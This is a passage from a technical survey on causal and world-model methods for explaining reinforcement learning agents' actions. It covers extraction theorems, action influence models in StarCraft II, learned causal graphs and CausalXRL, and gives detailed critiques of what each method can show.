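One could object that this separation does not hold for capable agents. If an agent needs an accurate model of its environment to perform well, then the model is part of the agent, and extracting it might explain what the agent does. The term "world model" is loose enough to encourage this view. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Several theorems now make the idea precise.

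*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes one decision and receives a utility, a numerical score like a reward. The agent knows how its environment has changed and must still choose well. The theorem covers changes to any of the environment's variables and random mixtures of these changes. If the agent chooses optimally in all these cases, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the utility, apart from some finely tuned exceptions. If the agent falls short of the best expected utility by at most δ, the recovered probabilities contain errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the recovered graph may miss weak causal links.

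The proof finds the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose it normally rains with probability p, which an optimal robot knows but we don't. We cover the lamp and tell the robot that, with probability q, someone will keep the day dry. Rain now has probability (1 − q)p. The short path takes 1 + 5(1 − q)p minutes on average and the long path takes 3, so the two are equal when (1 − q)p = 0.4. If the robot switches from the long path to the short one at q = 0.2, we can infer that p = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, meaning that it normally rains on half of all days.

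This calculation used the travel times of 1, 3 and 6 minutes and assumed the robot wants to save time. The theorem likewise takes the utility function as given. It also requires that the decision not affect any environment variable that affects the utility. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning problems, in which actions change the state and the state determines later rewards. Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to such problems.

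Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem for environments that actions do change. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and it can get from any state to any other. Its transition probabilities stay fixed over time. The agent's policy takes a goal as an extra input and always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the charger, then the depot", or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Then anyone who can query the policy can estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most

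√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = ½, δ = 0 and n = 51, the bound on the error is 0.1. It rises to 0.14 for an agent that is half as successful as possible (δ = 0.5). Reducing the bound from 0.1 to 0.01 requires sequences about a hundred times longer. The bound is weak for rare events. For P = 0.01, δ = 0 and n = 51, it is 0.02, which is larger than P itself, so the agent could treat the transition as impossible. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) notes that an agent may need high accuracy only on the transitions that decide whether it succeeds. Someone investigating an unusual failure might therefore find that the extracted model is inaccurate for the transitions involved.

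The extraction procedure gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 35% of the time. One goal is to turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in 20 presses. The other is to turn right first and then have the door open more than k times. The agent's first turn shows which goal it is more likely to achieve. For k = 6, an optimal agent turns right, because the probability of more than six openings is about 0.58. For k = 7, it turns left, because the probability of seven or fewer is about 0.60. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 7/20, or 0.35, for the probability that a press opens the door.

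Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the extraction procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents violated the theorem's assumption, since each failed completely on some goals. The extracted model's average error still fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the length of the goals the agents could handle.

Agents that optimize only for the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent, even an optimal one, reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability, because they can construct a policy that is optimal whatever the probability is. The delivery robot, for example, makes one choice per trip, and its policy is optimal whether the short path takes 4 minutes in rain or 40, so querying the policy cannot reveal that the actual time is 6 minutes.

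### What the newer theorems add

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement that the agent do well on every goal with a weaker one, that it do well on average over the test goals, and allows it to choose its actions at random. The average error of the extracted model then has one part that shrinks as 1/√n and another that is proportional to the agent's average shortfall. When the agent sees only part of the state, either-or bets on a future event reveal only whether the agent's best prediction is above or below one half. To recover the exact value, the tester has to offer the agent repeated choices between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, varying the odds each time.

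*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) also covers agents that choose at random and environments with hidden states, provided δ is below one half. For agents that see the whole state and don't choose at random, simpler goals with only two alternatives are enough, and the error falls faster, as (log n)/n. But Cifuentes points out that success on the test goals may take very little skill. In the partly hidden environments, an agent can choose its first action correctly and then move at random until it has made all the required attempts. It has to judge which result is more likely, but it doesn't have to plan a route or even recognise when it has succeeded. This works because the goals have no time limit, and the theorem might be false if delay were penalised.

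Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, extract models from agents that learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and following the policy afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′) + γV(s′)],

where the sum runs over possible next states and V(s′) is the expected return from s′. An agent normally learns Q from experience of the environment. Letcher and colleagues instead treat Q, V and r as known and solve for P. Each goal has its own reward and so supplies one equation for the unknown probabilities. With one goal, these may not be enough. In a maze where the only reward is for reaching the exit, two cells at the same distance from the exit have the same value, so the Q-values can't show which of them an action leads to. For finite environments with random transitions, the guarantee requires at least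 as many goals as states.

In their experiments, a few goals were often enough. On Reacher, a simulated arm, they extracted an accurate model from an agent that had trained on four position goals. New policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching target velocities, which the original agent had never trained for. On MountainCar, a simulated car in a valley, agents with velocity goals produced almost the same model as agents with position goals.

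The MountainCar result is direct evidence against using an extracted model to explain a reward. Two agents with very different objectives contained nearly identical models, so an analyst can't tell from the model which objective an agent had. Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with two older problems. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to look for the goal, and their own procedure uses a policy and a goal to find the model. Because the goal is an input to their procedure, extracting the model can't also reveal the goal.

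### From an extracted model to an agent's beliefs

An extracted model does not necessarily show what an agent believes about its environment. The theorems assume that the agent performs well in the real environment, and the model they recover approximates the real dynamics. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model. They make no claim about whether the agent uses it for planning or about what the agent knows.

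They also describe a version that comes closer to recovering the agent's beliefs. It assumes that the agent has its own model and acts nearly optimally according to it, even if the model is wrong. The same procedure then recovers that model. Suppose a planning robot that makes trips of many steps hasn't learned that the city resurfaced the short path, so it still takes the long path in rain. An accurate model of the street gives 2 minutes for the short path, which makes the robot's choice look like a mistake or an aversion to mud. The robot's own model gives 6 minutes, which explains the choice. This helps explain a policy, but it depends on assuming that the robot has a model, acts consistently with it, and pursues a goal that the analyst already knows.

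Even an agent's own model of its environment leaves out which observation triggers an action. It may also leave out causal relations between variables at the same moment. Transition probabilities alone generally don't determine whether the lamp depends on the rain or the rain on the lamp, and an agent can achieve every goal in an unchanged environment without knowing which. But an agent that must cope with broken lamps needs to know, which is why the 2024 theorem about changed environments recovers more causal structure than the 2025 theorem about new goals.

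Transition probabilities don't determine counterfactuals either, as Nayebi proves with a coin-toss example. In one environment, the outcome is 1 on heads and 0 on tails, whatever the action. In another, action 0 gives the same results but action 1 reverses them. Either action produces each outcome half the time in both environments, so their transition probabilities are identical. Suppose that action 0 has just produced a 1. In the first environment, action 1 would also have produced a 1, but in the second it would have produced a 0. To tell whether another action would have prevented a particular failure, an analyst needs to know how the noise affects each action's outcome, which the extracted model doesn't include.

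### When explaining a policy does require the dynamics

The lamp test needed no model of the paths because its only purpose was to find what triggers the robot's choice. The effects of a policy's actions, however, depend on the dynamics. Suppose a robot stops at a charger at noon. By changing its battery reading, a tester finds that it stops whenever the reading is below 40%. This identifies the trigger, but not what the stop achieves. Perhaps the robot would otherwise run out of power on a hill three hours later. To find out, the tester has to prevent the stop and see what happens that afternoon.

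Delayed effects are common in reinforcement learning because the return adds up rewards from a whole episode. This is why the method of Kekić and colleagues depends on the environment's dynamics, even though it aims to explain a policy. They add small random shifts to the agent's actions and let the environment respond, so each shift can affect later states and actions and the total reward. They run the environment itself, so they don't need to learn a model of it. For a robot on a real street, that may be too slow or too dangerous, in which case a learned world model has to replace the real environment. Any errors the model makes about untried actions then become errors in the explanation.

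## How does a causal graph answer "why this action and not another"?

An action such as stopping at a charger may lead to a reward only hours later, through a series of changes in the environment. A causal graph can trace those changes from the action to the reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, the starting point for much of the later work on causal explanations of agents, uses such a graph in its action influence model. The model explains why an agent chose one action and not another by comparing the effects of the two. The explanation is true only if the agent chose its action for those effects, which the model assumes without testing.

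### Drawing the graph and fitting its equations

An ordinary structural causal model has one equation for each variable, while an action influence model has a separate equation for each action that affects that variable. Every arrow in its graph is therefore associated with an action. Variables with no outgoing arrows are the reward variables. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes an action influence model as a collection of causal models, one per action. The model leaves out the policy, so it has no equation that determines the action, such as "path = long if the lamp is lit" in the delivery robot's causal model.

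The main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases, train armies and attack each other. Supply depots let a player support a larger army, and barracks train soldiers. *Explainable Agency in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Madumal, 2020) lists the graph's nine state variables and four actions.

| Action | What it changes | What the result depends on |
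|---|---|---|
| Build a supply depot | Number of depots (S) | Number of workers (W) |
| Build a barracks | Number of barracks (B) | Number of workers |
| Train a unit | Number of army units | Depots and barracks |
| Attack | Enemy units destroyed, enemy buildings destroyed | Number, health and location of army units, location of the enemy |

An expert first draws the causal graph's arrows by hand. Madumal and colleagues argue that people can easily specify the direction of causation, and that anyone can then check that direction against data. Later work tries to learn the graph instead.

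Regressions then fit the equations while the agent trains. At every step, the program saves the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It draws random batches from these records and, for each record, updates only the equations for the recorded action. For example, if the agent built a depot, the program updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. The equations can be rough, since they only have to be good enough for an explanation. Agents usually try more actions during training than afterwards, which helps the records cover more cases. But a variable missing from the expert's graph can still be a hidden confounder.

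To explain an action, a depth-first search starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until every path ends at a reward. For building a depot, the causal chain is depots → army units → destroyed enemy units and buildings. The later arrows represent the effects of other actions, so building the depot leads to a reward only if the agent goes on to train units and attack.

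### Complete, minimally complete and contrastive explanations

A complete explanation lists the whole chain with its current values, from the first variable the action changes to the rewards. In a large graph, this could overwhelm the reader. A minimally complete explanation keeps only the first variable, the variables immediately before the rewards, and the rewards themselves. If a chain runs through five variables before reaching the reward, the explanation leaves out the middle three. The depot's chain has no middle variables to leave out.

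Madumal and colleagues base this choice on psychological research showing that people explain actions mainly by their goals. A reward is only a number, so they describe the goal through the variables next to it, and they add the first variable as the immediate reason for acting. In the StarCraft graph, however, all four actions lead to the same two rewards, so the stated goal is the same for every action and only the rest of the chain can distinguish them.

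A contrastive explanation answers "why A and not B?" by comparing the minimally complete explanation for A in the actual state with the one for B in a counterfactual state. It gives the variables whose values differ, together with A's rewards. This follows Miller's principle that a good answer cites a difference between the fact (A) and the foil (B).

### Why supply depots and not barracks?

In the worked example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units, and has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. It builds a supply depot, and a user asks why it didn't build a barracks. The two chains are:

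- depots → army units → enemy units and buildings destroyed
- barracks → army units → enemy units and buildings destroyed

The counterfactual state differs from the actual one only in having three depots. The explanation therefore contrasts S = 1 with S = 3 and includes the two rewards. A sentence template leaves out the numbers 1 and 3 and produces the answer that building a depot was more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

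It is unclear where the 3 comes from. The formal definition keeps the variables before the barracks at their current values and uses the equations to simulate those after it. Building a barracks should then raise B and leave S at 1, but in the example B stays at 2 and S becomes 3. Elsewhere the paper calls the 3 the optimal or maximum value of S, and describes the counterfactual state as one in which the agent would choose the other action. On that reading, the explanation means the agent would have built a barracks if it already had three depots.

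That is a claim about the policy, since it is about when the agent's choice would change. The equations predict only what each action does, so they can't establish that claim. A direct test would be to give the policy the same state with S = 3 and see whether it chooses the barracks.

### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues checked their models by using them to predict an agent's next action. They used each equation to predict its variable's next value, then picked the action whose equation predicted the largest change from the current value. For example, if the equations predict one more depot, one more barracks or three more army units, the rule predicts that the agent will train units. They reasoned that an agent trying to follow the optimal policy will take the action with the biggest impact.

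This is a crude substitute for a policy. The rule ignores the reward, so a large loss counts as much as a large gain. It also doesn't rescale the variables, so one measured in hundreds tends to outweigh one measured in units.

They tested the rule in six environments, using linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks as the equations. The best accuracy in each environment ranged from 56.9% in BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, to 94.7% in StarCraft II. BipedalWalker has continuous actions, which the model can't handle accurately. Linear regression was usually about as good as a neural network.

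An accuracy of 94.7% is high compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four actions. But the paper doesn't report the accuracy of always guessing the agent's most common action. More importantly, the rule uses each equation separately and never follows a causal chain to a reward, so its accuracy doesn't show that the chains in the explanations are the agent's reasons.

### Actions that enable other actions

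*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same group, acknowledges the main weakness. The equations model the environment, not the policy, so they explain why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The follow-up adds a model of the policy and a way to mention future actions.

The second addition came from an analysis of how people explain agents. Thirty people watched StarCraft II agents, predicted their next actions and wrote 240 explanations of their behaviour. The researchers tagged the ideas in each explanation. Participants referred most often to actions and features of the game, and next most often to what the agent would do later. For example, one participant wrote that the agent would want barracks to train soldiers and attack.

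Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water on a road, which enables someone to slip on ice the next day, and the slip causes an accident. In the StarCraft example, building a barracks enables the agent to train soldiers. The later action is called the distal action. The 240 explanations show what people find natural to say about an agent, but they aren't evidence of how the agent chooses, since the participants could only watch it.

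The surrogate model of the policy is a decision tree trained on recorded states and actions to predict the agent's choice. To keep the tree readable, the researchers limit it to as many leaves as there are actions. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of the earlier prediction rule.

| Environment | Earlier rule, best equations | Small tree | Tree of unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
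| CartPole | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| MountainCar | 69.7 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Taxi | 74.2 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| LunarLander | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 97.4 | 86.0 |

The small tree does better than the equations everywhere, though by less than one point in LunarLander. One would expect this because the tree learns to predict actions directly.

The tree also gives a clearer answer to "why not barracks?" Suppose it predicts a depot when the agent has at most five army units and more than two barracks, and the agent now has three barracks. The method lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, just below the boundary, which changes the tree's prediction to a barracks. The explanation contrasts 3 with 1.99, meaning that the agent built a depot because it already had more than two barracks. Someone can test this by giving the real policy the same state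 with two barracks.

However, an accurate tree can still split on a variable that doesn't trigger the action. In the delivery robot's records, a tree that splits on rain predicts the path as well as one that splits on the lamp.

The next step can remove the trigger even when the tree includes it. The method keeps only the tree's variables that also lie on the action's causal chain and discards the rest as causally irrelevant. Suppose the tree correctly splits on the lamp. The chain from the robot's path to its reward contains only the minutes, so the method discards the lamp. The lamp has no effect on the travel time, but it is what the robot responds to. The same thing happens in one of the StarCraft examples, where the choice of a depot in the tree depends on both army units and barracks. Barracks aren't on the depot's chain, so the explanation includes only the army units.

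A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, predicts the distal action, the next action in the causal chain, from recent states and actions. The explanation includes this action only if it belongs to the current action's chain. For example, when the agent trains a marine, the earlier method's explanation is that the agent is trying to get more units to destroy more of the enemy. The distal explanation is that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units and is training a marine to enable an attack.

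The network learns which action tends to follow another, but this doesn't establish that the first action enables the second. In StarCraft II, the rules prevent a player from training marines without a barracks, so "enables" is correct. But the network could learn a sequence equally well if the agent merely tended to act in that order. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to block the first action and see whether the second was still possible.

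### Does the agent act for these effects?

Psychologists face a similar problem with animals. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) describes two systems that control behaviour. The goal-directed system learns what actions lead to and adjusts behaviour to what the individual currently wants, while the habitual system runs practised actions automatically. The two can look the same from outside, so *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* uses a standard test to tell them apart. Mice learn to press a lever for a flavoured drink, then get 45 minutes of free access to that flavour before the test. A mouse that presses for the drink will now press less than it does after filling up on another flavour, while a mouse that presses out of habit will carry on. A causal graph in which the lever produces the drink would explain both mice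 in the same way.

Suppose a StarCraft agent builds a supply depot once a minute by the game clock, regardless of what its army needs. If a user asks why it didn't build a barracks, the action influence model will again produce the explanation that the agent wanted more depots in order to destroy more of the enemy. Depots do support a larger army, and a larger army does destroy more, but the agent would have built the depot even if its army could not have grown any further. The method can't detect this because it uses the same graph, equations and search for both agents.

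This matters because the method is meant for model-free agents, which learn to act without learning a model of their environment and so don't work out the consequences of their actions before choosing. On a wet day, the chain still explains where the delivery robot's policy came from, because training favoured actions with good consequences. But if someone lights the lamp on a dry day, the effects count against taking the long path, and only the lamp explains why the robot takes it.

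This happened with an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level and the agent was rewarded for getting it, so "It runs right to get the coin" would have been a natural explanation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment in which researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, but it still ran to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed its behaviour when the coin moved. On the original levels, a causal graph of the game would give both agents the same explanation.

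Ward and colleagues propose a definition that separates these cases. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. If Alice's plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow by watering them. The full definition also allows for several reasons that suffice only in combination. Checking every combination is impractical, so the CoinRun experiment shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself.

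They also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its own model of the world contains a causal path from its decision through that outcome to something it values. If a graph contains such a path, the outcome is intended under some choice of equations, but not necessarily under all. A causal chain can therefore show only that an effect might have been the agent's reason.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading general knowledge of an environment can be. They trained three policies in the survival game Crafter, with rewards that encouraged finding diamonds, hoarding items or leaving monsters alone. A language model then explained the policies' choices using standard explanation tools. From each explanation, another language model derived five predictions about how the policy would act in altered states, and the researchers ran the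 policy to check them. For "why" questions, only 13% of the predictions were correct, although the explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency.

When the system first tested its claims on the policy and removed those that failed, 54% were correct. To test a draft's claim that the agent made a pickaxe because it wanted iron, for example, the system could remove the iron from the state and see whether the action changed. The comparison is imperfect because each explanation faced its own tests, and simpler claims may lead to easier tests. The same check would work on answers from an action influence model, though these explanations didn't come from one.

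Another option is to model how the policy is computed. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2022) object in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that action influence models need a ready-made graph, discrete actions and reward variables at the ends of chains. Their causal graph contains the rewards, transition probabilities and estimated values from which a planner calculates its policy. For the planning robot that didn't know about the resurfaced path, the graph can show that the outdated travel time caused the choice, because correcting that time changes the calculated action. This requires access to the calculation, but a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning doesn't represent these quantities explicitly, as the same researchers point out in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (2025).

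Zhang and colleagues did not compare CausalXRL with action influence models because those models estimate how actions change the state, whereas CausalXRL looks for dependencies among strategic features of the game. They add that an arrow tied to an action can be uninformative. For example, "attacking units damage the enemy base" is true whenever units attack the base, and anyone watching can see it.

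Some researchers still assume that a model of the environment explains the agent. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains agents' actions with a causal model of the dynamics, and checks the model partly by how well it predicts the next state. In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the model accounts for 99.9% of the variance. It would predict the next state equally well if the agent were pushing the cart at random, so this check doesn't show that the model explains why the agent chose its actions.

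## Can the causal graph be learned from the agent's own trajectories?

An action influence model needs an expert who can draw the causal graph, and for many tasks no such expert exists. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, by Zhongwei Yu, Jingqing Ruan and Dengpeng Xing, replaces the expert with statistical tests on the agent's recorded episodes. These tests can recover most of the graph if the episodes are varied enough. But the policy determines what the episodes contain, so a learned graph may lack edges that exist in the environment. Readers can easily mistake a missing edge for a fact about the agent's aims.

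### Testing one pair of variables at a time

The method requires someone to divide the state into named variables beforehand. The lunar lander task, where a small craft has to touch down gently, has seven, including the craft's height, speed and angle. Someone also has to list the outcomes of a step that are not part of the state, such as the fuel used, a crash, or coming to rest. The user supplies the reward function, divided into parts such as a reward for getting closer to the target, so the method doesn't have to learn it.

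The program then checks every possible edge from a current state variable or action to a next-state variable or outcome. It keeps an edge if the independence test described earlier finds a link between its two variables when all the other current variables are held fixed.

The other variables have to be included because the policy makes actions depend on the state, and a shared history makes state variables depend on one another. For example, an agent in a strategy game usually owns more supply depots as the game goes on, so the clock predicts the number of depots. But if we know the current number of depots and the agent's action, the clock doesn't improve the prediction, so the program leaves out the edge from the clock to the number of depots.

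Yu, Ruan and Xing prove that this rule finds exactly the true edges under two main assumptions. The first is that the next values are independent of one another given the current variables. The second, faithfulness, is that two variables are independent in the data only when the graph implies it. They also prove that under these assumptions the edges are the same whichever policy collected the data.

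*Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024) puts the time needed to learn a causal graph of n variables at up to order n³, because there are about n² possible edges and testing each one takes time proportional to n.

### From a graph to a causal chain

The tests produce one graph for all actions, but explaining one action requires only the edges that matter under that action. For the delivery robot, weather affects the travel time on the short path but not on the long one. Testing each action's records separately would reveal this, but it would leave less data for each test and couldn't work for continuous actions.

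Yu, Ruan and Xing use attention weights instead. A small neural network predicts each next value from its parents in the graph, and the weights are the shares that the parents contribute to the prediction. The weight of state variable i is

αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(kⱼ · q)),

where kᵢ is a vector learned for that variable, q is a vector computed from the action, and the 1 accounts for the action's own share. The weights therefore vary with the action but not with the state. Suppose weather is the only state variable that affects the robot's travel time. If k · q is 2 for the short path and −3 for the long path, the weather's weight is 0.88 on the short path and 0.05 on the long one. With a threshold of 0.1, the program keeps the edge from weather only for the short path.

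To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps, using the world model to predict the states and the agent's policy to choose the later actions. It copies the variables for each step, adds the edges for that step's action, and traces the paths from the first action's effects to a reward. To answer "why not B?", it runs a second simulation that starts with B. The chains in the original action influence model included neither time steps nor a policy.

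One example comes from Build-Marine, a StarCraft II task in which the agent has 15 minutes to train as many marines as possible. The agent increases its supply depots from 7 to 11. Over the next three steps the number of barracks rises from 1 to 6, and after four steps there are 6 marines, for a reward of 6. According to the paper, the agent builds depots so that it can build barracks and supply its marines.

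However, the game requires only one depot before a player can build barracks, and this agent already had seven. The agent later built the barracks and trained the marines, and it might have done so without the extra depots. The chain alone cannot show whether it would have, but a second simulation with a different first action could.

### How accurate is the recovered graph?

To measure accuracy, Yu, Ruan and Xing built a test environment with known equations. It has five state variables and one action with four possible values. One variable, for instance, copies a second variable under action 0 and keeps its own value under the other actions, with some noise. Two other variables grow over time, so they are strongly correlated although neither affects the other.

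Their method recovered the dependencies with 99.3% accuracy. Splitting the records by action and testing each part separately achieved 97.0%, and attention weights without a discovered graph achieved 90.0%. The equations contain 26 true edges among the 100 possible combinations of action, current variable and next variable. If the accuracy counts all 100, a method that found no edges would score 74%, so these scores are closer to a trivial baseline than they look.

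In Build-Marine, the baseline without a discovered graph also gave the game clock a weight of about 0.78 in predicting the number of depots after the agent built some, which wrongly implies that depots appear because time has passed. The independence tests removed the edge from the clock to the number of depots.

The researchers also used their model to train agents, by letting a policy practise on simulated steps. Compared with training without a model, this made learning much faster in CartPole and in the lander task with discrete actions, and led to higher returns in Build-Marine. In the lander task with continuous actions, the final returns were similar but learning was more stable. The results were close to those of dense models, which predict each variable from all the others, so using a sparse graph did not reduce performance much in these tasks.

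Yu, Ruan and Xing argue that using one model for both training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intention. This does connect the model to training, since an error in the model could have caused the policy to learn bad behavior. But the trained policy is a separate network that doesn't use the model when it acts. In the continuous lander task, they also used different graphs for training and explanation. They explained a previously trained policy using a threshold of 0.05 for accepting an edge. The threshold for training was 0.4, which admits weaker evidence and gives a denser graph.

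### Two missing edges

In the continuous lander task, the program found no cause for coming to rest, although a craft can't rest while it is moving quickly or has no leg on the ground. Yu, Ruan and Xing acknowledge that the policy gave too few opportunities to discover the causes, but they also infer from the missing causes that resting "is not an important consideration in the agent's policy".

In Build-Marine, the program found no edge from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers collect the minerals that pay for everything. The researchers conclude only that the agent hadn't tried building enough workers.

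The second interpretation is better for both cases. Resting earns a reward in the lander task. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the documentation for the standard version, landing safely earns 100 points and coming to rest ends the episode, so the craft comes to rest at most once per episode. The program had 150,000 recorded steps, so if episodes averaged 300 steps, at most 500 steps would show the craft coming to rest.

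The paper's own theorem also counts against the first interpretation. If the true edges are the same under every policy, a missing edge means that the test lacked evidence or that one of the theorem's assumptions failed, so it cannot show what the agent values under a particular policy.

This can go badly wrong with the delivery robot. Suppose its logbook lists the weather, the path and the travel time, and the robot never errs, so every short trip is dry and every long trip is wet. Once we know either the weather or the path, the other doesn't help predict the travel time. The test therefore removes both edges, and the travel time appears to have no cause. The lander interpretation would then imply that rain doesn't matter to the robot, although training produced this policy because rain causes delays. If the robot errs on 10% of days, the records contain all four combinations of weather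 and path, and with enough records the test recovers both edges.

A missing edge can still be a clue to what the agent does. It may mean that the lander rarely comes to rest, or that it always does so in nearly the same way. Counting the landings would distinguish these cases more directly than the graph does. Starting the craft near the ground at many different speeds and angles could recover the edge. Finding out whether the reward for resting shaped the policy would require retraining the agent without that reward.

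Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, measured how much the choice of data-collecting policy matters. This is the CDL method from the earlier comparison of world models, and it uses the same kind of independence test. They collected 1.8 million steps from a simulated robot arm with each of three policies:

- A policy that sought out steps where a dense model predicted better than the current graph led to a graph with 90.2% accuracy.
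- A policy that chose among skills at random led to 89.1%.
- A policy that sought out steps with large prediction errors led to 88.9%, because it kept repeating steps whose results were mostly random.

The differences are small, but the graph has 552 possible edges, so each percentage point corresponds to five or six edges. The environment was the same in all three cases. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) likewise reports that using the learned graph to guide exploration makes later causal discovery more accurate.

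Another response is to keep a probability for each edge instead of deciding whether it exists. In *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning*, Murillo-González, Xu and Liu (2025) do this for robots and sample a new graph for every prediction. In CartPole, their estimates mostly matched the true graph, but one real edge, from the pole's angular velocity to the cart's next velocity, received too low a probability. They suspect the data contained weaker evidence for it. Using one fixed graph instead of sampling reduced task performance by 3.2% in CartPole and 5.8% in a task where a robot arm pushes an object.

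### CausalXRL estimates effects between strategic features

CausalXRL instead learns a graph whose edges are meant to reveal a trained agent's strategy. In MicroRTS, experts nominate the graph's variables, which are counts of each side's units and buildings. An edge from blue barracks to blue light units, for example, means that the number of barracks affects how the number of light units changes over time.

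For each ordered pair of features, the program fits Bayesian additive regression trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and produces a range of plausible estimates. The model predicts the next change in the target feature from the source feature, all the other features and the game clock. The clock is there because features that change at the same stage of the game could otherwise seem to cause one another. The program then compares two predictions:

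effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x),

where x stands for the other features. In the first prediction the source is one standard deviation above its average, and in the second it is at its average. The difference estimates a conditional average treatment effect, which is the expected effect of changing the source when the other features have the values x.

The program keeps an edge if the middle 95% of the estimates for that edge are all positive or all negative. It builds a global graph by applying this rule to all the recorded episodes. For a local graph, it applies the same fitted trees to one game state and gives each edge a weight, so an edge can be strong in one state and absent in another.

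Zhang and colleagues tested whether CausalXRL's local graphs could predict an agent's actions in four environments, and compared them with a linear model and a single decision tree. The graphs in this test had state features and the action as variables. They also compared how long CausalXRL took to build a global graph with the time taken by PC and FCI, two standard algorithms based on independence tests.

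| Environment | Features | CausalXRL, % correct | Decision tree, % correct | Linear model, % correct | CausalXRL, seconds | FCI, seconds | PC, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 88.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 81.3 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 12.6 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 90.2 | 88.3 | 81.5 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 23.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 86.0 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 20.9 |

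CausalXRL is fast, and it predicts actions better than the decision tree in every environment except CartPole. But it is unclear how much of this accuracy comes from the graph. CausalXRL predicts with a sum of many trees, which is usually more accurate than a single tree, and it wasn't compared with the same kind of model without a graph. Its predictions also used some features that the graph did not identify as causes of the action. And the test left out every case in which the local graph contained no cause of the action and so could not explain it.

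Zhang and colleagues also left the method of Yu, Ruan and Xing out of their speed comparison. That method tests each pair of variables only once, while PC and FCI may test a pair many times with different sets of other variables held fixed.

### Rules, policies and missing confounders

Even an accurate graph of this kind is hard to interpret, because its edges combine the rules of the game with both players' policies. The rules let barracks produce light units, but the number of light units grows only if the blue agent chooses to train them. In one local graph, blue heavy units and blue ranged units reduce each other's numbers. No rule directly causes this, and Zhang and colleagues interpret the pair of edges as a trade-off in what the agent produces. In another edge, blue ranged units reduce the number of red heavy units. This effect depends on the rules of combat, on how blue uses its units,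 and on whether red builds heavy units and sends them to fight.

Replacing the red player, a scripted program that won a 2020 competition, with one that never builds heavy units would remove the last edge, even though the blue policy hadn't changed. A new blue policy that never trained light units would remove the edge from barracks to light units, even though the rules hadn't changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an edge can reflect many simultaneous actions by both players. They present the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour and don't claim to recover its internal reasoning. Finding out which player is responsible for an edge would require changing one policy at a time and rebuilding the graph.

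Real rules can also disappear from the graph. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the requirement for keeping an edge, from the middle 90% of estimates to their default of the middle 95%, the graph lost the edges from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red heavy units, even though workers come only from bases and heavy units only from barracks. The first edge was likely lost because a player usually has one base for most of the game, so the records contain little evidence about the effect of having a different number. Raising the requirement to 99% removed both edges of the trade-off between heavy and ranged units.

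CausalXRL also assumes that no confounder is missing. Zhang and colleagues justify this by stating that their features include all the relevant state variables. But in MicroRTS the features are unit counts, which omit the units' positions and health. The missing positions alone could create a false edge in the causal graph.

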